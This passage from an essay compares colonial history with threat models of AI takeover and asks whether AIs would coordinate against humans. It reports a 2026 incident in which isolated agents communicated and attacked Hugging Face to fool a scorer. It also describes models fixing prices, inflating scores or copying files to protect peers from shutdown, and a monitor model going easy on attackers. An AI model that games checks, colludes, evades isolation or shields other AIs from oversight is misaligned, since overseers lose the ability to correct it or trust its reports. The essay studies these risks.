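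Humans have a more direct form of control than Britain had. An AI can't run without hardware, and the owner of a data centre can switch that hardware off. But ownership protects people only while they can enforce it. After 1881 the Ottoman state still legally owned its salt revenues, but other people collected them. If AIs ran the power grid, guarded the data centres and managed the companies that owned them, a human shareholder might have legal title but no practical way to stop the AIs.

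### Rented AI and foreign loans

The Ottoman case suggests a slower way to lose control. Each loan solved an urgent problem, and no single loan gave the creditors control of the empire. A government or company that buys AI might lose control the same way. It saves money by letting AI handle its accounts, then its software, then its security. Each step makes sense by itself, but the staff who used to do the work leave, and nobody trains their replacements. After ten years the supplier can raise the price or change the terms, because the buyer can no longer manage without the AI.

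The comparison has limits because a debt grows at a known rate of interest and the lender has a legal claim to repayment, while a customer who stops renting AI owes nothing more. The customer can also switch to a competitor or run a model on its own computers. Competition among suppliers should keep most buyers safer than the Ottomans were, but it helps much less if all the available AIs share the same flaw or would act together.

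Dependence on AI could also be harder to escape than debt. The Ottomans' creditors accepted less than they had lent, and a state with a good harvest or higher taxes could pay them off. Japan replaced most of its foreign instructors by training its own people, whose skills caught up with theirs. A buyer of AI can't replace it this way if the AI improves faster than the buyer's staff can learn. Each year the buyer then loses more by giving up the AI, even if the supplier never behaves badly.

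For now, people run the companies that supply AI. A small country that uses American or Chinese models in its hospitals and army is mainly exposed to those companies and their governments, which is quite close to the Ottomans' position. It would depend on AI as a separate party only if the companies lost control of their models.

Japan's use of foreign loans suggests that the purpose of borrowing matters more than the amount. Japan borrowed little until it had its own army, tax system and engineers, then borrowed heavily to win a war. Buyers of AI could likewise use it first for work that leaves them better able to cope without it, such as training staff, securing their computers and checking other AI systems. They could also switch it off for a day now and then to test whether they can still do the work, though even one day might be too dangerous for a hospital or power company that had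 already let its experts go.

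## Whether rivalry among the strong protects the weak

A weaker party that can't catch up may still survive if stronger ones block each other from conquering it, as the Ottoman Empire did after its bankruptcy. But in the same decades, European powers took almost all of Africa, partly because each feared that another would get there first.

The inequality R − C > T treats trade as something that will continue if nobody attacks. A trader with a rival can't count on that. Let q be the chance that the rival will take the territory if the trader doesn't, and L the harm this would do to the trader, for example through high tariffs or a hostile army on its border. Conquest then pays when

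**R − C > (1 − q)T − qL**

The pepper company expected 6 million from conquest and 7 million from trade. Suppose a rival's conquest would cost the company 2 million on top of the lost trade. The company will then attack if it puts q, the chance of that conquest, above about 11%, even though it would rather trade. But a rival can also raise C, the cost of a war, by selling the kingdom guns. If the guns add 2 million to C, the company will attack only if q is above about 33%. The guns would also make the rival less likely to attack, so q should fall.

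### Siam between Britain and France

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and is the usual example of a state that survived as a buffer. In December 1892 its legation in London offered not to cede land to anyone without British approval if Britain would defend it. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) reports that Britain declined and later advised Siam to give France the land it wanted "and save the rest". In July 1893 French gunboats sailed up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up the east bank of the Mekong, which is now most of Laos.

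Britain threatened war only when it thought France was about to take Battambang and Siem Reap, two provinces much closer to Bangkok. The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, did not want another great military power on the eastern frontier of British India. British merchants also had nearly all of Siam's foreign trade, which French tariffs would have destroyed.

Siam did have some leverage. In July 1894 the British representative in Bangkok reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating a French protectorate. Jeshurun thinks the Foreign Office suspected Siamese officials of feeding the representative alarming stories. Even so, the report frightened Rosebery's successor into reviewing the whole policy, and he decided to seek a joint guarantee with France. He had 130 Gurkha soldiers sent to occupy a disputed town on the upper Mekong so that he would have something to bargain with.

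Britain and France signed a declaration about Siam in January 1896 without consulting it. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, an American ambassador's despatch, includes the text. Each power promised not to send troops into the basin of the Menam (or Chao Phraya), the river on which Bangkok stands, without the other's consent. Each also promised not to seek exclusive privileges there or help a third power to do so, but neither promised to defend Siam. In a despatch, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, the British prime minister explained that he had chosen this area because only it affected British commerce.

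Salisbury insisted that Siam's rights to the rest of its territory were undiminished. The Siamese legation tested this by advertising for Englishmen to work as Siamese officials near the French border, and the Foreign Office replied that it would not allow this. In the *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides* of 1904, Britain and France recognised each other's influence on either side of the basin. Siam ceded Battambang and Siem Reap to France in 1907 and its rights over four Malay states to Britain in 1909, partly in return for more authority over foreigners in its courts.

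Jeshurun worked from British and French archives, which are good evidence of why those two powers held back but weaker evidence of how much Siam's own diplomats contributed. Jeshurun suggests that the archives in Bangkok might show more. King Chulalongkorn was also modernizing the government in these years, which left foreigners with fewer excuses to take over.

### Ethiopia's rifles

Menelik II, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, got more out of European rivalry than Siam did, because the rivals sold him weapons. The textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* lists Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy among his suppliers. By 1887, when he ruled only the kingdom of Shewa, he had imported about 25,000 modern rifles, according to African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa*. In 1889 he signed a treaty with Italy, but only the Italian version made Ethiopia a protectorate.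 Menelik kept buying arms and denounced the treaty in 1893. He then led perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with modern rifles, against an Italian invasion. At Adwa on 1 March 1896 they killed about 6,000 of Italy's soldiers and captured another 3,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

In agreements of 1891 and 1894, Britain had recognised almost all of Ethiopia as Italy's sphere of influence, according to *The Treaties with Abyssinia*, a 1935 newspaper article on Papers Past. The colonial powers had also agreed in 1890 to restrict sales of modern guns across most of tropical Africa. But France did not want Italy to control the land behind its port at Djibouti. Many of Menelik's rifles came through that port, so one major supplier with different interests was enough to keep Ethiopia armed.

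Menelik could exploit the rivalry among European powers only because he ruled a large state that could pay for guns and feed an army. He also used European rifles to conquer peoples to his south, such as the Oromo and the Kaffa, who had no comparable suppliers.

Ten years after Adwa, Menelik's colonial neighbours stopped competing. In a treaty of December 1906, Britain, France and Italy promised to preserve Ethiopia's integrity (US Office of the Historian, 1906). They also agreed that if the existing order broke down, Britain would protect its interests in the Nile basin, Italy would protect the land behind its two colonies and a connection between them, and France would protect the land behind its own coastal territory and the railway from Djibouti. The three powers expected Ethiopia to fall apart when Menelik died, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*.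 The British foreign secretary told Parliament that the agreement would be valid without Menelik's consent (Hansard, 1906).

The three powers also agreed to supervise arms shipments together and to issue permits only at the Ethiopian government's request (the text is in another American despatch, *Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*). The agreement helped the emperor against rebels, but it also meant that his suppliers now kept one another informed.

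Ethiopia stayed independent for nearly thirty years after that. When Italy prepared to invade again in 1935, Britain refused to sell arms to either side, which mostly hurt Ethiopia because Italy made its own. Britain and France wanted Italy's support against Germany and did little to stop the conquest.

### When the counterweight leaves

Native nations around the Great Lakes had played European powers against one another for nearly two centuries, according to the National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground*. During the War of 1812, Britain fought alongside Tecumseh's confederacy and secretly planned to support a Native buffer state south of the lakes, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Indigenous Title and the War of 1812*. Britain then made peace without securing that state. The peace treaty promised Native nations everything they had held in 1811, but the United States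 largely ignored this clause and Britain showed little interest in enforcing it, according to the National Park Service's *War's End*. Kiel's *Re-drawing the Line* adds that British traders were turning from furs, which Native people supplied, to grain and raw materials. Britain therefore had less reason to compete for Native friendship, and the United States could dictate terms.

Further west, the Blackfoot could still change trading partners. In 1821 the Hudson's Bay Company, a British firm, gained a monopoly on the northern fur trade. Hall argues in *Before the Medicine Line* that Blackfoot traders then dropped their opposition to American expansion and encouraged American companies to come up the Missouri, which forced the firms to compete for their business.

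States between two rivals have usually done worse than Siam. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that such buffer states were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence. She attributes this to a commitment problem, in which each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, also counted political entities that controlled land and people but lacked diplomatic recognition. One chapter, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), finds strong support for the same pattern, but none for the idea that territorial disputes explain it.

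### The partition of Africa

European powers controlled roughly 10% of Africa in 1870, mostly along the coasts and in the far north and south. By 1914 they controlled about 90%, and only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent.

When one power hesitated, another could step in, as happened on the coast of what is now Cameroon. Around 1880, Duala kings there asked Britain for protection, and Britain put them off. In July 1884 they signed a treaty with Germany instead. A British consul arrived with an offer five days after the Germans had raised their flag.

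That November the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, brought fourteen states together at the Berlin Conference. No African ruler took part. Despite its reputation, the conference drew few of Africa's borders, but it required any power that claimed new coastline to notify the others and maintain some authority there. The rule did not formally apply inland, but it made claims that existed only on paper less secure and gave each power another reason to hurry.

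*Africa and the Victorians* (1961), by the historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher with Alice Denny, argues that British ministers saw little value in most of tropical Africa. On this account, Britain took Uganda and the upper Nile mainly to keep other powers away from the river on which Egypt depended, and it wanted Egypt to protect the route to India. Critics reply that this explains British expansion in East Africa much better than in West Africa. France was already pushing inland from Senegal by 1880, two years before Britain occupied Egypt, and British merchants on the Niger feared French tariffs. But in both regions, Britain had been content to leave the land alone, and took it because another power might get it.

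Fear of rivals can't fully explain the partition of Africa's interior, since Britain and France had been rivals for centuries without dividing it. Medicine, steamships and better guns had recently made conquest easier. Once conquest was almost as attractive as trade, even a small chance that a rival would move first could lead a state to choose conquest.

The powers then divided the continent without going to war with one another. In 1890 Britain gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland as part of a deal over East Africa. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and both countries prepared for war. France withdrew, and the two agreed on a boundary the next year. Once two powers had agreed on a boundary, an African ruler on one side could no longer turn to the power on the other side for help.

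Rivalry could also keep the great powers out of a territory without helping the people who lived there. In 1884–85 they recognised the Congo as the possession of King Leopold II of Belgium, partly because each would rather the territory went to a weak owner who promised free trade than to a strong rival. Leopold's agents forced people to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who resisted. The population may have fallen by millions, although nobody had counted it beforehand.

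### Why rivalry saved Bangkok but not the Congo

| Territory | Did the rivals agree? | Could the weaker party switch sides? | Did holding it give an edge over the rival? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Siam | Yes, that neither would take it | It could threaten to | A large one | Independence |
| Siam's outlying provinces | Yes, on who could press where | No | Some | Siam lost many of them |
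| Ethiopia before Adwa | Britain and Italy did, but France had other interests | Yes, between arms suppliers | Some | Victory over Italy |
| Great Lakes after 1815 | Yes, Britain left the land to the United States | Less and less | Little for Britain | Dispossession |
| Most of Africa | Yes, in a series of deals | Only until the rivals agreed | Governments feared so | Colonization |

The weaker party benefited wherever it could switch sides, but it could do so only while the rival powers were at odds and wanted what it had to offer.

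Agreement between the rivals could protect a territory or leave it unprotected, depending on whether they could divide it. Almost all of Britain's trade with Siam passed through the Menam valley, so whichever power held Bangkok would have had most of what both wanted. It was safer for the two powers to keep each other out of the valley than to fight over it. The outlying provinces, however, were easy to divide. Once each power had its own zone, it no longer had to fear its rival's reaction there, and the people in that zone faced a single stronger party.

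Fear that a rival would take a territory could also either protect it or hasten its conquest. Britain was prepared to fight to keep France out of central Siam because French control there would have harmed Britain so much. Where nobody was ready to resist, as in much of Africa, the same fear led governments to seize land before their rivals could.

### Rival AIs and rival AI companies

People who use AI today are in a position somewhat like the Blackfoot's. Several companies compete to supply it, so a customer who dislikes one can switch to another. Some companies release models that customers can keep and run themselves, much as Menelik could keep a French rifle. While this lasts, it should get people better terms. But it depends on customers having something the suppliers want, and they might not if machines did nearly all the work and AI companies earned most of their income from one another.

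Strong AIs might also restrain one another by competing. In Thompson's model, an AI takes less from people who can move to a rival's territory. Colonial Africa offers a partial test. In the 1920s and 1930s, many people left French Upper Volta for the British Gold Coast, where they could earn wages on cocoa farms and avoid forced labour. French officials worried about losing them, but forced labour remained legal until 1946. Leaving helped those who went much more than those who stayed. Thompson also mentions the economist Joshua Gans's argument that an AI might not try to seize everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs it might be unable to control.

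The comparison looks worst for humans on the advantage of moving first. Most African colonies added little to their owners' military strength for years. Computing power and electricity could make an AI stronger almost immediately, and it could use that strength to get more of both. If two AIs each double in strength every six months, one that starts six months late will stay at half the other's strength. L would then be very large. In the pepper example, raising L from 2 million to 20 million lowers the q at which the company attacks from 11% to about 4%.

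An AI that would otherwise rent computing power from people might seize their data centres because it suspected another AI of planning to seize them first. Matthew Barnett's argument that AIs would do better to earn wealth lawfully assumes that they can safely wait for it. Similarly, a state that feared a rival's AI might take over data centres in a smaller country, even an allied one, before the rival could get access to them.

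AIs might be better at trusting each other than nineteenth-century foreign ministers were, because they could perhaps inspect one another's code or jointly build a system to enforce a deal. This would reduce the danger of a race, but it would also make it easier for them to divide what humans own. Data centres, mines and power stations are easy to split up, as Siam's outlying provinces were.

The legal system may be the human institution most like central Siam, the valley Britain protected because its merchants traded there. Guive Assadi expects AIs to use shared courts and property records to hold one another to contracts. If they did, wrecking those institutions would harm all of them, so they might agree to leave the institutions alone. They could still agree to cancel humans' property titles, much as Britain bargained away Siam's claims outside the valley.

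Siam's legation once told the British that it would not mind becoming another Belgium. But Belgium had signed the 1839 treaty in which the great powers guaranteed its neutrality, while Siam got only a promise that its two neighbours made to each other. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain honoured its guarantee and went to war, largely because it did not want the German navy across the Channel. Belgium recovered its independence after four years of occupation. If AIs ever made a settlement that affected humans, humans would likewise be safer as a party to it, with at least one strong AI that would suffer if the others broke it.

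## Whether advanced AI would act as one civilization

AIs would make a settlement with one another only if no single AI, or united group of them, could decide the outcome alone. Much of the writing on AI risk treats AI as a united group, a people with shared interests arriving from outside, as the Spanish arrived in Mexico. In that case, humans would have no rival AI to turn to.

### A population of copies

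Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this picture in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs could overpower humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a skilled person, because there could be so many. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company with enough machines to train one can run a huge number of copies as soon as the training ends:

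**years of AI work = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)**

Karnofsky assumed that training an AI would take 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training could then run 320 million copies for about a year. They would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the American armed forces by more than 100 to one. If training had taken only three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, all these numbers would be a tenth as large, but the copies could earn money and rent more machines.

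Karnofsky openly assumes that the copies would work together, and this arithmetic doesn't show that they would. He considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one can bring down civilization. He replies that if AIs are willing to coordinate against humans, what matters is their total number and resources. That is true, but his argument depends mostly on the assumption that they would coordinate.

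Suppose all AIs together have a strength of 100 and humans have 20. If AIs with a strength of 60 attack humans and the rest defend them, each side has 60. If the rest stay neutral, humans have only 20 against the attackers' 60. Disunity among AIs therefore helps humans much more if some AIs defend them than if those AIs stay neutral.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls a similar prospect "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Country of geniuses in a data center*, reported Amodei's warning that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagined 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone production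 and weapons research, among other jobs. A nation with such AI might have the same advantage over one three years behind as Second World War marines would have over medieval swordsmen.

The geniuses in the June essay work for whichever nation has them, so the nation is the stronger party and the AIs are its soldiers and staff. Amodei also worries about companies in this position, and gives the East India Company as an example. This version of the colonial comparison applies even if AIs have no loyalty to one another, since their owner's orders would make them act together. In an AI takeover, they would have to act together against their owners' wishes.

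### Why copies might hold together

The best reason to expect advanced AIs to act as one civilization is that so many of them are copies of one model. No colonizing people had millions of members with the same upbringing. Copies that face the same evidence will tend to reach the same conclusion, even if they never communicate.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of turning on their users. If the chances are independent, about ten agents will turn, and there is practically no chance that 100 will. If the agents are identical and in identical circumstances, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 turn at once. The average is ten in both cases, but an uprising is a realistic risk only if the agents' behavior is correlated.

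Copies can also exchange long messages in seconds, and the line between AIs and humans is easy to see. But copies of the same mind can have different goals. If one copy negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, they aim for different prices. Copies are united only to the extent that they care more about the same outcome, such as the survival of their model, than about their separate jobs.

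### Rival makers and different users

Most AIs have jobs that divide them from one another. Competing companies build them, customers with opposing interests use them, and they work alongside people in businesses and governments. An AI helping to run a shipping firm may gain more from cooperating with the firm's human staff than with a rival's AI.

Guive Assadi argues that greater rationality wouldn't remove the two obstacles to bargaining that James Fearon identified, missing information and the commitment problem. Some writers expect AIs to make their promises credible by sharing their code. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and resemble brains more than software that an engineer can formally verify. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a back door in it that the other, less sophisticated AI couldn't find.

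A conspiracy must also stay secret, and Matthew Barnett points out that this gets harder as the conspiracy grows. If each AI that a plotter approaches has a 1% chance of telling a human, the plotter has about a 37% chance of making 100 approaches without exposure. Approaching only copies of itself would be safer if the plotter knew they would keep quiet, but that would leave out every other company's AIs.

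Assadi also doubts that AIs have a particularly alien culture, and considers the values of most leading models closer to Assadi's own than the average person's are. The models did learn from human writing, but their statements about ethics are limited evidence of how they will act when a task conflicts with those statements.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They argue that an AI's abilities give it power only when people give it access and authority, which organisations tend to do slowly, and that familiar safeguards such as audits, limited permissions and security monitoring can restrain it. If they are right, humans have no AI party to trade with or fight, and the colonial comparison applies only between people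 with better tools and people with worse ones. Their view describes most uses of AI so far quite well, but it is harder to reconcile with what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway.

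The agents organised themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message on their main board, 53 of them had posted there. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. METR thinks this may be because the agents were the same or similar models doing similar work. They divided up the labour, and one coordinator gave out roughly 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack.

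Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, and METR noticed none that benefited from the others' work without contributing. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Nobody exposed this plot, although in the conspiracy example a 1% chance of exposure per agent was enough to make a large plot risky.

Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The agents' reasoning suggests more ordinary motives. METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though it had little time to check the results. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and only 21 wanted to help peers or the collective. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped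 every agent, so most had a selfish reason to take part.

Many of the agents that made sacrifices also had little to lose, because they were nearly out of computing budget or believed they had already ruined their chances. At least one still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run early after others urged it to.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader of the post suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. That explains why the agents cooperated, but not why they didn't leave the risky work to others.

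Training may explain the rest, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained in certain cases to collaborate with other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by another of the investigators, cites OpenAI's account that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training produced the habit of collaborating, better training might remove it, but companies also have a reason to strengthen it because they want agents that work well in teams.

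The group was far from perfectly united. Agents suspected one another of impersonation, and some began signing messages to prove who they were. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when none replied. Another judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Copies that reason alike can coordinate easily, but they are less likely to catch one another's errors.

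About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and almost all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle. The incident is good evidence that copies with a common aim can combine without any human asking them to. It provides very little evidence about whether they would combine with Anthropic's or Google's models, or against humans in general. Few of them showed any interest in deceiving people, and METR found no plan to gain power over humans. Because the 1,200 agents were nearly identical, their behavior is closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones.

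Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this a security failure that better isolation would have prevented. But OpenAI had already paused some tests to fix a security problem, erasing an earlier message board in the process, and the agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack escalated. By then most of them had stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Ordinary safeguards helped, but it is unclear how much more damage the agents would have done if so many had not stopped.

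### When AIs compete or watch each other

Tests that bring together different models are a better guide to whether AIs would unite across companies. In early 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to make as much money as they could. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers and charged a large markup to one that ran short of stock. Members of human cartels also collude against customers while taking advantage of one another.

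There is some evidence that AIs protect each other even without such a payoff. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues gave models from several companies tasks that, done honestly, would lead to another AI being shut down. The models sometimes inflated the other AI's score or copied its files to safety, although nobody had told them to protect it. They may have been acting out a familiar story, and saving one AI from deletion is much less serious than joining a revolt. Still, the result is a reason to worry about plans to have AIs supervise other AIs.

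METR had to rely on that kind of supervision in its own investigation. The records were too long for people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review them. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no deliberate lying but was not confident it would have detected any.

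A bias like this could help misaligned AIs without any agreement between them. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If the defending AIs tend to judge the attackers' conduct favourably, people could lose much of that protection even if none of the defending AIs intends to help the attackers.

### The Proclamation of 1763

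Colonizers were also divided, but this often did little to help the people they conquered. The Spanish kept Peru even though Francisco Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro quarreled over the spoils and their followers fought a civil war. Pizarro's brother had Almagro executed in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro three years later.

Disunity could also hurt the weaker side by preventing the stronger side's government from keeping its promises. In October 1763 King George III forbade British colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. Britain had just won the region from France and was already fighting a war it could hardly afford against several of the native nations there. The proclamation also banned private purchases of native land and ordered settlers already west of the mountains to leave.

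Many colonists ignored Britain's 1763 ban on settling west of the Appalachians. Soldiers drove settlers out of western Pennsylvania and burned their cabins, but the settlers came back. George Washington privately called the ban a temporary way to calm the Indians, and had an agent look for good land west of the boundary. In 1768 British officials bought a large area south of the Ohio River from the Iroquois, although the Shawnees and others who hunted there had not agreed to sell it. By the time of the American Revolution, tens of thousands of colonists lived west of the mountains.

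Native leaders who believed the king wanted to keep settlers out would have been largely right, at least for the first few years, but they would still have lost their land because he lacked the capacity to police the settlers. Assadi cites a similar lack of capacity as one reason for the later removal of the Cherokees, though President Jackson also had little wish to stop the settlers.

With AI, the party making the promise might be a company, a government or an AI that had reached a bargain with people. The settlers would correspond to the copies, modified versions and rival models which that party couldn't control. In the July incident, OpenAI's instructions limited what the agents could do, and the agents discussed these limits at length while working around them. They didn't reliably follow their own rules either. When coordinators told other agents to hold off on some action, one agent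 noted that many were doing it anyway.

An AI developer can stop or retrain every copy that runs on its own computers, whereas George III couldn't change what the settlers wanted. The developer loses that power over stolen copies and over copies that users download after it publishes the model's weights. An AI that sincerely wanted to keep a promise to humans would have the same trouble restraining copies it couldn't find.

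A united AI population would be much more dangerous if it turned on humans, but it would also be better able to keep its promises to them. If AIs were divided, humans would have a better chance of finding allies among them, but a treaty with one group would not stop another from taking what the treaty protected. Humans would need an authority strong enough to police every group. Britain had only a few thousand soldiers to hold a line more than a thousand miles long. A company that runs millions of agents and must leave most of the checking to other agents could be similarly stretched.

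## Shared bodies and the need to live side by side

The settlers who crossed King George's line and the Shawnees who hunted there wanted the land for much the same reason, which was to live off it. Colonizers and colonized belonged to one species, so they needed the same food and water, caught the same diseases and could have children together. An AI has no such body, so it lacks one of the colonists' main motives for conflict but also several of their reasons for restraint.

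### Disease, war and hunger in the Americas

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 published regional estimates to put the population of the Americas in 1492 at 60.5 million. Half of the combined results fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Over the next century the population fell by about 90%, to roughly 6 million. So much farmland went back to forest that the regrowth probably helped cool the planet slightly.

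In *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022) report estimates of the original population of the Americas from 10 to 120 million, and losses of 75 to 95%. They included every earlier estimate without judging its quality, so the range mostly reflects how much scholars disagree.

Scholars also dispute the cause. According to the "virgin soil" theory, Native Americans died mainly because they had never encountered smallpox, measles and other Eurasian diseases. The rival theory is that disease was one of several causes, along with killing, forced labour, hunger and falling birth rates. Koch and colleagues consider epidemics the main cause and think war, slavery and hunger added to the losses.

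Lack of exposure to a disease was dangerous even without conquest. When smallpox reached Iceland in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 36% of the population, according to the historian David S. Jones. But infection alone can't explain why some peoples did so much worse than others. Livi‐Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, notes that the Taínos of the Caribbean were nearly extinct before smallpox arrived in 1518, although other infections may have come earlier. In Peru, civil wars were the main cause of population decline in the first two decades of Spanish rule. In the Jesuit missions of Paraguay, the Guaraní population grew from 40,000 to more than 140,000 between the early 1640s and the early 1730s despite repeated epidemics, according to *Misiones paraquariae*. Births there far exceeded deaths in normal years.

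Some arithmetic shows why the years between epidemics matter so much. Suppose an epidemic kills 30% of a population of 100 every twenty years, five times in a century:

| Yearly change between epidemics | Population after a century |
|---|---|
| Grows 2% | 122 |
| Grows 1% | 45 |
| No change | 17 |
| Shrinks 1% | 6 |

A people can recover from epidemics and grow larger than before, or be nearly destroyed by the same epidemics, depending on whether the survivors have enough food, safety and family life to replace the dead. Colonial rule often took these away. Jones explains that hunger weakens the immune system, so it is hard to separate the effects of hunger and disease even in a single death. Governor William Bradford of Plymouth estimated that 950 of 1,000 people died in one New England outbreak. American Indian magazine's *The Plague Apocalypse Is Us* argues that many of them died because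 almost everyone fell ill at once, so hardly anyone could nurse the sick.

Europeans may not have brought all the diseases. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) attributes the epidemics of 1545 and 1576, which killed 7 to 17 million people, to local rodent-borne fevers that drought made worse. Collen and colleagues instead link such an outbreak to a strain of salmonella.

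Physical evidence is scarce. Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) reports that archaeologists have identified no mass burials from colonial-era smallpox. They may not have found the graves yet, or too few people may have been left to dig them. The magazine puts deaths from smallpox at 3 to 4 million, while Acuna-Soto and colleagues put the toll of Mexico's first epidemic alone at 5 to 8 million. Infection probably killed more people than any other cause, but nobody can say with much confidence how many deaths each cause accounts for.

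This makes the Americas a poor guide to how many people an AI would kill. Much of the dying there came from diseases that one group of people caught from another, and people can't catch a disease from software. Disease also won't keep an AI out of a region, the way malaria and yellow fever kept Europeans out of the African interior for centuries.

An AI could also use disease deliberately with less risk to itself. A human who releases a plague may catch it or lose friends and family to it. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes his team's attempt to find ways AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be nearly 100% lethal. But even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would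 still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

### Food and local knowledge

Early colonists often couldn't feed themselves. In the autumn of 1609 the Powhatans stopped trading with the English at Jamestown, in Virginia, and besieged the fort. Most of the people inside were dead by spring. About half the Plymouth colonists died in their first winter, 1620–21. Tisquantum, a Patuxet man who had learned English after an English captain kidnapped him, then showed the survivors how to plant maize. An epidemic had killed the rest of his village, and the colonists had built their town on its cleared land.

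Better equipment didn't remove this dependence. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside a creek in the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Needing people's help is a reason to keep them alive and friendly, but it can also cause fights. Hungry English colonists in Virginia took corn from Powhatan towns by force when they couldn't trade for enough. The colonists' dependence was also temporary. After Opechancanough's attack in 1622, they were secure enough to regularly burn Powhatan crops.

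AI doesn't need food, but it depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. In some ways it is in a weaker position than the Jamestown colonists, who could hope for a ship from England. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that could do it, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and the ability to keep operating without people. The last would be very hard today.

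Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could wait, keeping people working until it had built machines to replace them. That seems right, and it resembles what happened in Virginia, where the colonists' need for Powhatan corn delayed the worst fighting but did not prevent it. But the reply assumes that the AI is already in control. Before then, the people who run the power stations and chip factories can still refuse to help, so their position is strongest early on.

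### Families with a stake in both sides

Marriage sometimes gave people a reason to keep the peace. In 1614 Pocahontas, the daughter of the Powhatans' paramount chief, married the English planter John Rolfe, which helped secure a peace that lasted until 1622. In Canada, French and British fur traders married Cree and Ojibwe women, whose relatives supplied the traders with furs and protection. Their descendants became a distinct people, the Métis, many of whom worked as traders and interpreters. When Canada took over their settlement on the Red River in 1869–70, the Métis resisted and won a promise of 1.4 million acres for their children, but newcomers and speculators ended up with much of the land.

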